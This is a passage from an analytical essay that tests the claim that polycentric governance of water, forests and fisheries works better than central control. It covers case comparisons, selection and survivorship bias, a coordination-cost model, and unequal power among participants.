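They scored each case on the type of problem and on six features of governance. Capacity is whether a regime has the money, staff and knowledge to carry out its policies. Fit is how well institutions match the extent, timing and workings of the water problem, so a groundwater district that covers only half an aquifer has poor fit. Interplay is coordination across levels of government and across sectors. The other three are decentralization, participation by people outside government, and adaptiveness, which includes the use of local and scientific knowledge.

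Three combinations, or pathways, led to success.

| What the successful regimes had | Type of problem | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, without decentralization | Pollution | 2 |
| Capacity, participation and adaptiveness | Pollution | 7 |
| Capacity, fit, interplay, decentralization and adaptiveness | Pollution or groundwater | 9 |

Four cases followed two pathways, so the three pathways together account for 14 of the 17 successes. Their joint consistency is 0.98 and their joint coverage is 0.67. Capacity is the only feature that appears in all three.

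The pathway that combines decentralization and interplay is closest to polycentric governance and has the most cases. One is Tuppal Creek, an intermittent stream in Australia's Murray-Darling Basin. Landholders and a regional agency started a project there that involved several levels of government, and they monitored the results and adjusted their aims as they learned.

The pathway without decentralization shows that centralized regimes can succeed too. In Mexico's Tlaxcala Atoyac sub-basin, a hierarchical system with enough money and little municipal involvement raised the share of wastewater treated. The other example appears to be Singapore, judging by the order of cases in the appendix. The Mexican sub-basin is also listed among the failures, as a decentralized regime without capacity, which shows that transferring the work to municipalities doesn't help if they can't pay for it.

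But the evidence for this pathway is thin. Seven conditions that can each be present or absent make 128 possible combinations, and the 41 cases cover only 21 of them. To simplify the results, fsQCA lets researchers assume how some of the unobserved combinations would turn out. "Capacity without decentralization" in a pollution problem covers 16 combinations, only two of which had a real case. Bilalova and colleagues assumed that the other 14 would also succeed. They reasoned that better fit or more participation wouldn't turn a success into a failure, which is plausible but untested in these cases.

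Some decentralized regimes also failed. Decentralized groundwater regimes with poor fit failed in all six cases, including three with adequate capacity. Decentralized regimes without capacity, fit or interplay failed in all ten cases.

Bilalova and colleagues published every score, so their cases can be sorted roughly into polycentric, fragmented and centralized regimes. The table gives the number of successes in each group. A feature counts as present if its score is above 0.5.

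| Regime | All cases | With capacity | Without capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized, good interplay | 12 of 15 | 10 of 11 | 2 of 4 |
| Decentralized, poor interplay | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Not decentralized | 2 of 11 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 9 |

The first column of results resembles the finding from 2014. Decentralized regimes with good interplay succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for the other two groups. But 11 of the 15 decentralized regimes with good interplay had capacity, while only two of the 11 centralized regimes did, so money and skilled staff could explain much of the gap. Both centralized regimes with capacity succeeded, but two cases are far too few to show whether such regimes do better or worse than decentralized ones with capacity.

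Supporters of polycentric governance can reply that capacity may partly result from the regime. Local authorities that can tax their own water users may raise money that a distant ministry wouldn't spend on them. The scores can't settle this, because they don't record whether capacity or the regime came first. Authors may also be more likely to mention a lack of money when a program failed, which would make capacity look more decisive than it was.

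Either way, the successes are not evidence of resilience in the sense of premise 2, because the study didn't examine how well the improvements withstood a later shock. It recorded whether governance had improved an existing problem, yes or no.

### Kenya's water reform

Kenya's Water Act of 2002 makes it possible to study a regime as it changes. The act created a national water authority with regional offices and gave local associations of water users a formal role. Upstream farmers may therefore have to deal with downstream farmers as well as with the state. This arrangement is closer to polycentric governance than most of the canals in Nepal are, provided that the associations can make some of their own rules.

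In their review of the field, Elizabeth Baldwin and colleagues list their own 2016 study of Kenya's irrigation reform among those that found polycentric governance at least partly effective in letting users devise rules that suited local conditions. They cite a 2017 study of Kenyan water governance by McCord and colleagues for the finding that polycentric governance gave people room to experiment and learn, and that it can emerge in response to an outside shock.

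Both findings support the idea that polycentric regimes can adapt, but they don't show that the reform made Kenya's rivers more resilient, because there was no similar river under central control for comparison.

The finding about shocks also complicates the comparisons of basins. If a drought leads a government to share its authority, polycentric regimes will tend to be in places with a history of trouble, and a survey could make them look worse than they are. It could also make them look better than they are if only capable governments manage to carry out such a reform.

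### A review of 179 studies

Baldwin and colleagues found 179 peer-reviewed empirical articles on polycentric governance published between 2006 and 2020. Many used the idea only as a frame or a recommendation, so the team looked more closely at the 112 that examined polycentric governance itself. Only 33 of these stated explicit hypotheses or propositions. The team had hoped to compare causes and outcomes systematically across cases, but too many articles did not clearly distinguish the two, so it summarized the articles' conclusions instead. The review is therefore a good guide to what researchers have reported, but it does not independently test their findings.

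About half of the 112 articles assessed performance, with mixed results. Many found that polycentric arrangements improved resource use or the capacity to adapt, though often only partly or only where the authorities could coordinate effectively. Others found them ineffective, badly adapted to change, or harmful to people outside the arrangement. Many studies in poorer countries raised the concern that reforms meant to create polycentric governance had weakened the authority of local users.

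Nearly a dozen articles reported that polycentric governance gave people opportunities to experiment and learn, but at least five noted that this didn't happen automatically. Several reported greater resilience to shocks, but two of these are the 2012 and 2014 river basin comparisons, which the review mistakenly describes as forest studies. The review therefore adds less independent support than you would expect from its number of studies. At least a dozen articles reported higher transaction costs, eight reported weak accountability, seven reported the exclusion of marginalized groups, and four reported manipulation by powerful interests. These counts can't show whether benefits or harms are more common, because most of the articles weren't designed to look for either.

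Some of the articles suggest when polycentric governance is more likely to work. Villamayor-Tomas (2018) found that it adapted better to changes in water conditions than to changes in energy prices. Sandström and colleagues (2020) found that it worked better where policies conflicted between levels of government than where a problem crossed borders between neighboring jurisdictions. If that holds generally, polycentric governance would handle one of these problems less well in river basins, which often have both.

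The review provides little evidence on how polycentric regimes compare with centralized ones. The team searched for articles that used the term "polycentric," which a study of a well-run national water ministry would be unlikely to use. Single case studies were the most common design, Europe and North America supplied the most cases, and most studies covered two years or less.

The few longer studies show that a regime's performance can change considerably over time. Biddle and Baehler compared two water systems over several decades and found that political elites could reshape institutions for better or worse. Morrison (2017) found that polycentric governance of Australia's Great Barrier Reef had changed in small, unintended steps that left it less well adapted.

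## Selection of cases and the problem of cause

Premise 4 is that the form of governance caused the difference in results. This wouldn't follow even if every comparison so far had favored polycentric regimes. Researchers may have picked regimes for their success, or found only those that had survived. Polycentric regimes may also have developed mainly where people cooperated easily anyway. With dozens of possible causes and only a few cases, a feature can also match the results by chance.

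### Studying the successes

Suppose that 40 of 100 polycentric regimes succeed. Researchers publish studies of 80 percent of the successes, because a village that saved its forest makes a good subject, but only 10 percent of the failures. Someone who read all 38 studies would see 32 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 84 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. More research of the same kind wouldn't help. With 1,000 regimes, the studies would cover 320 successes and 60 failures, which is still 84 percent but looks more convincing.

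Readers could correct the figure if they knew how much more likely researchers were to study a success than a failure. Here the ratio is eight to one. The same published record would imply a true success rate of 57 percent if the ratio were four to one, and 73 percent if it were two to one. But nobody has a full list of regimes, so nobody knows the actual ratio.

Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, wrote that the defense of common property rested mainly on hundreds of separate studies of successful cases. Such cases suited scholars' first aim, because a single good counterexample refutes the claim that users can't govern a resource themselves. Showing how often users succeed, or whether they do better than a ministry, requires a fair sample.

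The same bias can also make centralized regimes look better. Ostrom recounts in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, her chapter for Ingram and Hong, that many observers thought tropical deforestation and the collapse of ocean fisheries confirmed the worst predictions about shared resources, and repeatedly called for outside authorities to step in. Suppose researchers had studied 80 percent of the failures among the 100 regimes and 10 percent of the successes. They would have published 48 failures and 4 successes, so the same regimes would have seemed to succeed 8 percent of the time. Centralized regimes also look better when people write up only their largest failures. If 5 state fisheries collapse while 55 state forests slowly thin out, a reader who hears of 5 disasters may assume that everything else is going well.

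### Regimes that lasted

Agrawal observed that most writers on the commons implicitly count a regime as successful partly because it has lasted. This makes old regimes look good by definition, and it hides the ones that disappeared. Suppose 1,000 villages set up the same rules five centuries ago, and a tenth of the remaining regimes collapsed each decade through bad luck. About five would still exist. A researcher who visited them might credit their rules for their success, although the villages whose regimes collapsed had the same rules.

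Ostrom's long-lived Swiss, Spanish and Japanese cases raise a concern about survivorship bias, though she also compared them with failed and fragile cases. Several of those weaker cases were fisheries and none of the long-lived ones were, so the type of resource may partly explain the difference in outcomes. Her laboratory experiments are less open to survivorship bias, because the groups weren't chosen for having lasted. But they tested communication and fines in groups of eight volunteers, not whole regimes.

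### Places where cooperation was already easy

Trust between neighbors could lead to both good institutions and a healthy forest, even if the institutions had little effect on the forest. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes a version of this objection from Singleton and Taylor, who argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors." They thought this explained why some communities can satisfy her principles and others can't. Harkes, who studied customary marine management in Indonesia, similarly thought that trust, legitimacy and transparency held institutions together.

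Distance from markets could have the same effect as trust. In a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India, Bardhan found less cooperation where villages had closer links to towns or markets. If remote villages are also more likely to keep their own institutions, a simple comparison will make the benefits of remoteness look like effects of the institutions.

The bias can also make institutions look worse than they are. Wade, who studied 31 south Indian villages, thought environmental risk was crucial in getting shared institutions started, so they may be most common where conditions are hardest. Agrawal and Chhatre studied 95 Indian community forest systems and found that forests with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when the forest was already in poor condition, which could produce this correlation even if guards help.

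### Thirty-five possible causes

In *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources* (2001), Agrawal compared three influential books on the commons, by Wade, Ostrom, and Baland and Platteau, with a larger set of studies. Wade alone listed 14 conditions that help users manage a resource, and altogether scholars had named perhaps as many as 35 factors as critical. Agrawal called making such lists "a flawed and impossibly costly research task."

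Suppose a researcher checks three successes and three failures for 35 yes-or-no conditions, none of which affects the outcome. If a coin toss decides whether each condition is present in each case, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one condition will match the results perfectly, either present in every success and absent in every failure or the reverse. The researcher could then wrongly report that condition as the cause.

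More cases make a perfect coincidence unlikely, but they don't make it easy to learn how conditions interact. Thirty-five yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than 34 billion ways. Pahl-Wostl and colleagues recommend choosing a few variables carefully, based on which ones researchers expect to interact. This helps, but it brings back another problem Agrawal criticized, that many scholars focused narrowly on institutions and neglected their surroundings. For example, researchers who leave out the price of timber can't find out whether it mattered more than the village committee.

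### Two tests of the design principles

Cox and colleagues tried to get beyond individual cases by coding studies published since 1990. The published version of their review covers 91 studies, and an earlier version covered 112. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive of Ostrom's principles) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers, which had a median of 2, compared with 4 for all the studies.

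They also coded 77 cases of communities managing a resource, recording whether each had succeeded over the long term and which principles it satisfied. The table counts successes where each principle was present and where it was absent. The totals vary because many authors didn't mention every principle.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
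| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
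| Government accepts users' right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested authority | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was associated with success, and the association was strongest for monitors who answer to the users. It was weakest for nested authority, the condition closest to polycentric governance and the only one that was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Communities succeeded in 68 percent of cases with nested authority and 36 percent of cases without it, but the 36 percent figure is based on only 11 cases. The sample included no regimes run entirely by a state, so the test compares community-managed resources only with each other and can't show whether they do better than central control.

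Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of these cases to see which principles worked in combination. They counted 39 successes and 30 failures. Successful cases met 8.7 of the 11 conditions on average, and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Among cases that met more than nine, between 83 and 100 percent succeeded, depending on whether the resource was a forest, an irrigation system or a fishery. (The article's text says that all of them succeeded, which conflicts with its own table.)

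They then used qualitative comparative analysis, in the yes-or-no version of the method behind the river basin studies. Rules that suited local conditions and benefits that matched contributions seemed to matter most for every type of resource. Nested authority again looked less essential, since in both irrigation and forestry, one of the two combinations that led to success included every condition except that one.

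Only 27 cases had complete information, though, and 11 yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2,048 ways. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, first assuming every unrecorded condition was absent, then assuming it was present. The combinations changed, and they warned against drawing general recipes from them. They also coded some cases differently from Cox and colleagues and concluded that the field needs better coding guidelines.

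Their definition of success causes another problem. They considered trust, conflict and fairness among users as well as the state of the resource, so that a regime that saved the fish but left its users in bitter conflict would not count as a success. This definition is sensible, but it overlaps with the conditions they were testing. If benefits don't match contributions, users are more likely to see the regime as unfair, which makes it less likely to count as successful regardless of the state of the fish stock.

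### What coding inherits from the published record

Coding many studies reduces the risk of being misled by one persuasive case, but it still leaves out failures that nobody wrote up. How much this omission matters depends on how researchers chose their cases.

Choosing cases by outcome doesn't, by itself, explain the pattern that Cox and colleagues found. Suppose nested authority has no effect, and 40 of 100 regimes with it succeed, as do 40 of 100 without it. If researchers study 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures in both groups, the published record shows 32 successes and 6 failures for each. The recorded success rate is 84 percent instead of 40, but it is the same in both groups, so the record still correctly shows no effect. Medical researchers rely on the same principle when they recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people to look for the cause of a rare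 disease.

A false link between nested authority and success appears if researchers also prefer cases that fit the theory. Suppose they write up 80 percent of the successes that have nested authority and 40 percent of those that lack it, but 10 percent of the failures that have it and 30 percent of those that lack it.

| | Published successes | Published failures | Apparent success rate | True success rate |
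|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nested authority | 32 | 6 | 84% | 40% |
| Without nested authority | 16 | 18 | 47% | 40% |

The published gap is larger than the one Cox and colleagues found, although in this example nested authority does nothing.

Some evidence suggests this kind of preference wasn't strong. Of the 91 studies, 31 never mentioned Ostrom's principles, so their authors were probably not looking for cases to confirm them. Those studies supported the principles slightly more than the other 60 (an average of 3.97 compared with 3.60), though the difference could be due to chance. This doesn't rule out subtler bias. When Cox and colleagues disagreed with an author's interpretation, they used the author's. This kept their own views out of the data, but the data still reflect the views of each study's authors. An author explaining a failure also has reason to look for whatever was missing,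 and may never ask whether a successful village lacked it too.

Successes made up 57 percent of the cases that Baggio and colleagues used, far less than the 84 percent in the invented record. An editorial, *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management* (2010), also gave the impression that disappointments were about as numerous as successes. But if researchers were just twice as likely to study a success as a failure, 57 percent in the sample would imply a true success rate of 39 percent.

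The 2016 test is also less independent than it looks, because it reused cases from 2010. Most of the cases were secondhand, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Coding the Commons* (2015) warns that data coded from case studies are often hard to compare and limited in scope. Baldwin and colleagues found that some case studies in the newer literature on polycentric governance assumed good outcomes instead of testing for them.

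### What a close look at one case can add

Defenders of case studies can reply that statistics often miss how an institution works. Gautam and Shivakoti studied two forests in Nepal that both had paid guards, so a yes-or-no variable for guards would have treated them alike. In one, the households hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were cutting too much wood by the end of the study. The municipality had also banned all harvesting there, although villagers had traditionally gathered leaf litter and fallen twigs. The contrast suggests that it matters whom the guards answer to.

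Researchers can check such explanations by process tracing, which means working out the steps that should connect a cause to its result and looking for evidence of each. If supervision by users protected the first forest, researchers should find evidence that users noticed careless guards and did something about them, and that cutting fell afterward. If cutting had already fallen before the households hired anyone, the explanation would be much weaker.

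Statistical and case-based approaches can also be combined. Barnett and several co-authors (2016) went back to the cases to investigate questions that the coding by Baggio and colleagues had left unresolved. They found further support for the coding's conclusions and more detail about where coding goes wrong. The two teams overlapped, so the check was not fully independent. Even a well-documented mechanism shows only that an institution worked in one place, not how many other villages tried the same thing without success.

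### Designs that could separate cause from selection

When a government changes its regimes in stages, the places that change later can be compared with those that change first, as in Indonesia, where provinces gained districts at different times. Suppose a country plans to move 30 river basins from a ministry to several independent authorities, ten at a time. Researchers could compare the first ten with the other twenty, then see whether outcomes in the second ten change in the same way after their move. This works only if the order doesn't depend on how well the basins are likely to do. If the ministry started with its best-organized basins, the first group would look good even if the move had no effect.

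Imposing a reform avoids the bias that arises when keen communities volunteer, but it also changes what researchers are testing. Groundwater pumpers in Los Angeles obeyed their limits partly because they had written them. If authorities created by decree did badly, governments would have good reason not to create them, but the result would be weaker evidence about authorities that users built for themselves.

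Researchers can compare regimes across a boundary without a reform to study. Where a forest continues across a district line, with users in charge on one side and the state on the other, the soil, rain and timber prices should be nearly the same on both. The method is less useful for water and fish. If an aquifer lies under the boundary, heavy pumping on one side lowers the water in wells on the other, so some of the benefit of better management goes to the side that is managed worse. Even in forests, villagers can cut trees on the other side of the line, as some appear to have done near the monitored areas in Uganda.

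Matching, the method used in the study of Nepal's community forests, does not control for unrecorded differences between cases. Long panels, which follow the same regimes for decades as researchers did with the Indrawati canals, remove the unrecorded differences that stay constant. Panels are especially useful because regimes change. Cox and colleagues sometimes coded the same community as two cases, for example a historical success and a modern struggle with timber markets. This is reasonable for counting cases, but a panel would show whether the institutions weakened before the forest did. Baldwin and colleagues found that studies covering ten years or more are becoming more common, but Pahl-Wostl and colleagues note that researchers still have little guidance on which periods to compare.

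Random assignment would be the most direct way to address selection bias, but it is rarely possible for whole regimes. A regime includes courts, property rights and powers to tax, and few legislatures would assign these at random or leave them unchanged for the decades needed to test resilience. There are also too few basins. A trial would need about 95 basins in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60 and 40 percent, and the European project on river basins had 29 in total.

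The trials in Peru and Uganda avoided this problem by randomly assigning one part of a regime, monitoring by residents. Researchers could also randomly assign shared data, a joint committee or a cheap way to settle disputes. Mutual adjustment between independent authorities is harder to assign. Researchers can invite two water districts to cooperate, but if they require it, the districts are no longer fully independent.

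## The costs of coordinating many authorities

Premise 5 is that the gains from polycentric governance exceed the costs of coordination and of unequal power. Coordination involves transaction costs, which are the time, money and effort people spend on information, bargaining, monitoring and enforcement. Some articles in the review by Baldwin and colleagues reported that polycentric governance raised these costs, but the review doesn't show how large the increase was or whether the gains outweighed it.

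### Where the costs come from

Authorities that share a river have to find out what the others are measuring and planning, and they may pay twice for the same survey if they don't. They also have to bargain, which takes time, and West Basin's pumpers lost part of their aquifer to seawater while they negotiated. Delay does the most harm in a drought, which helps explain why national governments sometimes step in, as Australia's did in the Murray-Darling Basin.

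If a decision needs everyone's consent, each authority has a veto. Suppose each authority is 95 percent likely to accept a sensible cut in water use, whatever the others decide. The chance that all of them accept is 77 percent with five authorities but only 36 percent with twenty. Requiring less than unanimous consent reduces the risk that one refusal blocks the cut. West Basin's 1955 agreement, for example, could take effect without every pumper's signature.

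Responsibility can also become unclear, because each authority can blame another when a river stays polluted. Schlager and Blomquist (2008), in *Embracing Watershed Politics*, defend having many authorities in a river basin but concede that some water problems fit no agency's program and get worse while nobody deals with them.

### How many authorities are too many?

Suppose that each of n authorities gains g a year from having rules that fit local conditions, and that every pair of authorities must coordinate at a cost of c. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total gain is gn and the total cost is cn(n − 1)/2. Dividing both by n shows that the gain exceeds the cost only while

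g > c(n − 1)/2

With g = 10 and c = 1, that means fewer than 21 authorities. The net gain is highest with 10 or 11, because each new authority adds 10 to the total gain but also adds a cost of 1 for every existing authority it has to coordinate with. The eleventh adds as much cost as gain, and every authority after that lowers the net gain.

The limit disappears if all authorities coordinate through one shared body, such as a joint committee, at a cost of c each. The net gain is then n(g − c), which grows with n whenever g is greater than c. The shared body also has its own running cost, which is set at 20 a year in the table.

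| Number of authorities | Total gain | Net gain, coordinating in pairs | Net gain, using a shared body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 52 | 52 |
| 11 | 110 | 55 | 79 |
| 21 | 210 | 0 | 169 |
| 30 | 300 | −135 | 250 |

The shared body can also make mistakes. Suppose that once every ten years it overestimates the river's flow and each authority loses 30. Each would lose an average of 3 a year, so 21 authorities would still come out 106 ahead in an average year. But in the year of the mistake, they would lose 630 between them. Authorities that made their own estimates might make more mistakes overall, but rarely all in the same year. A shared body can therefore improve average results while making the regime less resilient. It might also start to impose uniform rules, which would reduce g. If it could overrule its members on everything, the regime would no longer be polycentric.

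Some resources require fewer agreements between pairs of authorities than the formula gives. Ten towns along a river mainly need to deal with their neighbors upstream and downstream, which takes 9 agreements instead of 45. Ten cities that pump from one aquifer may need all 45, because each city's wells can lower the water table for the others.

### Two German rivers

The European Union's Water Framework Directive requires member states to restore their waters to good condition, to plan by river basin in six-year cycles, and to consult the public. Each of Germany's sixteen states implemented it in its own way. Newig, Schulz and Jager (2016), in *Disentangling Puzzles of Spatial Scales and Participation in Environmental Governance*, used planning documents and 27 interviews to compare two of them, studying the river Wupper in North Rhine-Westphalia and the Hase in Lower Saxony.

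Many bodies shared the planning on the River Wupper. The district governments and a water board, the Wupperverband, competed but also worked together. In 2010 they merged two similar annual meetings they had held separately. More than 100 stakeholders took part in 25 local workshops, which helped identify over 900 measures, such as removing barriers in the river. The Wupperverband and the district government then guided most of the work.

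Lower Saxony did roughly the opposite. The state's environment ministry and its agency controlled the planning and relied on municipalities, local maintenance associations and others to carry out the measures voluntarily. Some of these groups used this freedom to fit projects to local conditions. But the municipalities had to set up their own coordinating body, participants complained of more bureaucracy, and it was hard to see who was doing what.

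Between 2008 and 2014, the number of stretches of water in good ecological condition on the Wupper doubled, to about a quarter of the total. The Hase improved little over the same period, with only 2 of more than 70 stretches reaching good condition. Newig and colleagues concluded that having many centers of authority helped planning but made implementation less effective. This is plausible, because planners benefit from many sources of local knowledge, while people rebuilding a riverbed need to know who will pay for it and who will do the next stretch.

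But the two rivers differ in other ways. The Hase's main problem is manure from intensive livestock farming, which local farmers had reason to play down. The Wupperverband's members must pay substantial fees, while the main local forum on the Hase had €15,000 a year for measures. Money could therefore explain part of the difference, as it could in the 41 published cases of water governance. Newig and colleagues also warned that rivers take years to respond, which makes the improvement on the Wupper hard to credit to the new planning process.

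### Overlapping forums in California

Authorities often coordinate in policy forums, such as committees and planning groups where agencies and water users meet. People who work on one bay may have to attend several, and each takes time. *Transaction Costs and the Perceived Effectiveness of Complex Institutional Systems* (Lubell, Mewhirter and colleagues, 2017) starts from the theory that participants are more likely to consider a forum effective when the benefits of solving shared problems outweigh the transaction costs of reaching agreement there.

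This is close to the model's comparison of g and c, but Lubell and colleagues studied what participants thought, not what happened to the water. People who found a forum a waste of time may also have stopped attending, so the views of those who remained may make the costs look too low.

Lubell and Morrison, in *Institutional navigation for polycentric sustainability governance*, compared how people deal with the complexity of polycentric governance in California's San Francisco Bay and on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They found that people around the bay dealt with it in ways that increased collective welfare and adaptive capacity, while people on the reef protected their own interests and limited adaptive capacity. Both places have complex governance, so complexity alone can't explain the difference. Coordination is probably easier where people want to solve the same problem, but we can't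 tell how much easier from two places with such different histories.

### The Great Barrier Reef

Governance of the Great Barrier Reef region, which is about the size of Italy, once looked like a model for others. In *Navigating the transition to ecosystem-based management of the Great Barrier Reef, Australia*, Olsson, Folke and Hughes (2008) studied the shift to managing the whole ecosystem, a period that included the 2004 expansion of no-fishing zones. They considered interactions among people and organizations at several levels central to that shift.

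Morrison (2017) noted that many studies of polycentric regimes describe them only at a single moment. In *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef*, she followed the reef's regime over a longer period, drawing partly on in-depth interviews. By her account, a "state-of-the-art system" governed every kind of threat to the reef in 2011, whether from the sea, the land or the global climate, but it then became less effective even as it grew more complex. In *The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex* (2017), a summary for general readers, she described "a tangled web of bureaucracy" that made it harder to react to coral bleaching.

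Nobody planned this maladaptive drift. Anyone who counted the regime's authorities and the links between them would have thought it was getting more polycentric, and might have expected it to perform better.

The case doesn't show that complexity caused the decline. Global warming causes the bleaching, and no authority in Queensland can stop it. Governments may also have added programs because the reef was already in trouble, and there is no similar reef under a single authority for comparison.

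*Building blocks of polycentric governance*, a later study of the reef by Morrison and Bodin, tracked patterns of coordination over time. It reports that adding new venues (the bodies in which people negotiate and decide) can help a regime specialize and let more people participate, but can also fragment the regime's overall capacity to resolve conflicts and adapt to new problems.

The model suggests why a regime might keep adding authorities even when each addition leaves the group worse off. Suppose each pair of authorities splits the cost of coordinating. A twelfth authority gains 10 and bears half the cost of eleven new links, for a net gain of 4.5. The other eleven bear the remaining 5.5 between them, so the group loses 1 overall. Founders gain from creating new authorities until there are about 20, when almost the whole net gain to the group has gone. The farmers in the aquifer example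 overpumped for the same reason, because others bore part of the cost.

### Does adding authorities make a regime less stable?

When authorities respond to one another, a small disturbance can fade or grow. Suppose whenever one water district pumps more than planned, every other district pumps an extra tenth of that amount the next year. With five districts, an extra 10 units one year leads to 4 the next year and 1.6 the year after. With twelve districts, the same 10 units lead to 11, then 12.1, and the excess keeps growing.

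Molla, DeIonno and colleagues (2022), in *Governing change*, modeled a much more detailed version of this problem. They generated thousands of imaginary regimes in which resource users, non-government organizations and decision centers all influence a shared resource. Each group can divide its limited effort among lobbying for or against a policy, helping or undermining other groups, and trying to move authority to a decision center that favors it (venue shopping). For each regime, they looked for a balance in which no group would gain by changing its own mix of tactics, then calculated whether the regime would return to its previous state after a small disturbance.

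Regimes were less stable when they had more decision centers, greater differences among the groups, or stronger dependence of the groups on one another. The number of connections had no noticeable effect, perhaps because some connections counteract others, whereas every response in the pumping example pushes the same way. Regimes were more stable where non-government organizations made up a larger share of the groups, possibly because these organizations help others build lasting institutions. Venue shopping was also associated with stability, although it wasn't clear which caused the other.

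Supporters of polycentric governance can accept all this, because stability in the model means returning to the same state after a small shock. That is closer to Holling's idea of stability than to resilience, and a regime that always returns to its old rules may fail when the climate changes. Molla and colleagues suggest that instability may allow complex regimes to respond to outside change. But an unstable regime can also change for the worse, as the reef's regime seems to have done.

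The model assumes that groups know the whole system and that their attempts to influence policy drive events. Molla and colleagues therefore caution that its results may not apply where governance is mainly top-down or where a government has a very high capacity to enforce its rules.

### Do the costs fall with experience?

Authorities that have worked together for years know whom to call and which data to trust, so coordination should take less effort. If c falls from 1 to 0.5 in the model, the limit rises from 21 authorities to 41. Some of the German evidence fits this. The Wupperverband dates from 1930, and Newig and colleagues concluded that institutions that had developed over time mattered more than an ideal division of territory. In Los Angeles, Central Basin's users obtained their judgment within six years of the local water district being created, while West Basin's users had needed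 sixteen years. Central Basin's users could also build on what their neighbors had learned.

Experience doesn't always help. The Mojave agency failed even though it hired a lawyer who knew the earlier Los Angeles cases, and the reef's regime became less effective as it aged. Long-standing partners can hold grudges, and each new authority has to build its working relationships from the start. Molla and colleagues also cite the argument that stable arrangements lower transaction costs by letting people learn about one another. Adding decision centers may reduce this benefit if it makes a regime less stable.

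### What a single authority has to pay

Critics of polycentric governance sometimes compare its costs with those of an ideal central authority that has good information and obedient staff. Schlager and Blomquist tested this ideal by imagining a group of like-minded people with complete power over a river basin and no existing agencies in their way, then asking whether they could manage everything in it together.

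Even this group would need detailed, up-to-date information about every part of the basin, and it would have to weigh salmon against irrigation with no common unit of measurement. It would also have to make sure its staff carried out its policies and convince farmers and investors that those policies would last. Easing one of these problems tends to worsen another. Vague instructions save the leaders time but give the staff more freedom to do as they like. Giving staff secure jobs protects a policy from the next leaders but makes it hard to remove people who do the work badly.

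Schlager and Blomquist argue that the leaders would create separate agencies and programs to simplify their task, and so end up with much of the fragmentation they had hoped to avoid. Something like this happened at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal corporation set up to develop a whole river valley. Its three directors disagreed, so each took charge of a major activity, and electric power eventually dominated the rest.

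This is a good argument against assuming that central control has no costs. It doesn't show that central control costs more than dividing authority, because independent authorities also have to supervise staff and keep promises, and must coordinate with one another too. Divisions of one agency at least have a common superior who can settle their disputes.

Schlager and Blomquist's main real example in this part of their book, the Columbia River in the northwestern United States, can be used to support either side. More than 50 major dams supply the region with cheap electricity, but the number of salmon and steelhead trout returning each year has fallen from at least 10 million to about 1 million. In 1980, Congress created a council with its own staff and funding to plan for both power and fish. The council improved cooperation between state and tribal agencies, but the salmon did not recover.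 Schlager and Blomquist see this as evidence of how hard comprehensive management is. But Congress had left the region's many existing governments in place, so a supporter of central control could equally blame them for the failure.

The model can also include the hidden costs of central control. Suppose a central regime must spend an extra h on information and enforcement in each locality, which local authorities don't have to spend. Polycentric governance then does better as long as g + h > c(n − 1)/2. If h is 5, the limit rises from 21 authorities to 31.

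There are few real estimates of h. Comparisons of forests in the Indian Himalaya and of groundwater basins around Los Angeles both suggest that central management can be expensive, although Orange County's lack of pumping limits probably explains much of its extra cost.

Budgets also leave out unpaid hours. On both German rivers, environmental groups that relied on volunteers struggled to send someone to every meeting. Officials could attend as part of their jobs, but volunteers had to give up another evening for each new forum or miss it.

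## Unequal power among the participants

Premise 5 also requires that the gains from polycentric governance outweigh the harm from unequal power. Even a regime that coordinates with little effort fails this test if most of the gains go to the few users who are able to take part in every decision. On the two German rivers, volunteers missed meetings because they lacked time. Many users also lack money, information or friends in office.

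In *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems*, Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2017) criticized scholars of polycentric governance for studying how authorities connect to one another far more closely than how power is spread among them. They argued that this had made the theory "power-free," often unintentionally. For example, two river basins can have identical committees, but in one of them a single company may get its way on every committee.

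The charge isn't quite fair to Vincent Ostrom, whose test for a polycentric system was that no single office had a monopoly over the legitimate use of force. But that test covers only formal authority, and people also gain influence informally.

### Three kinds of power

In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), Morrison and colleagues define power as the uneven capacity of different actors to influence the goals, process and outcomes of governance, and divide it into three kinds.

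*Power by design* is the formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and distribute money. Scholars usually call REDD+, which pays for forest carbon, polycentric because many organizations take part in it. But the state often still owns the forest, so it can set the terms on which villagers take part.

*Pragmatic power* belongs to the people who carry out and interpret the rules from day to day. Members of Brazil's river basin committees can represent a sector, such as water users or state officials, for only two years. Well-connected members got around the limit by arranging to represent a different sector each time their term expired. This kept newcomers out but also preserved the committees' knowledge of past decisions.

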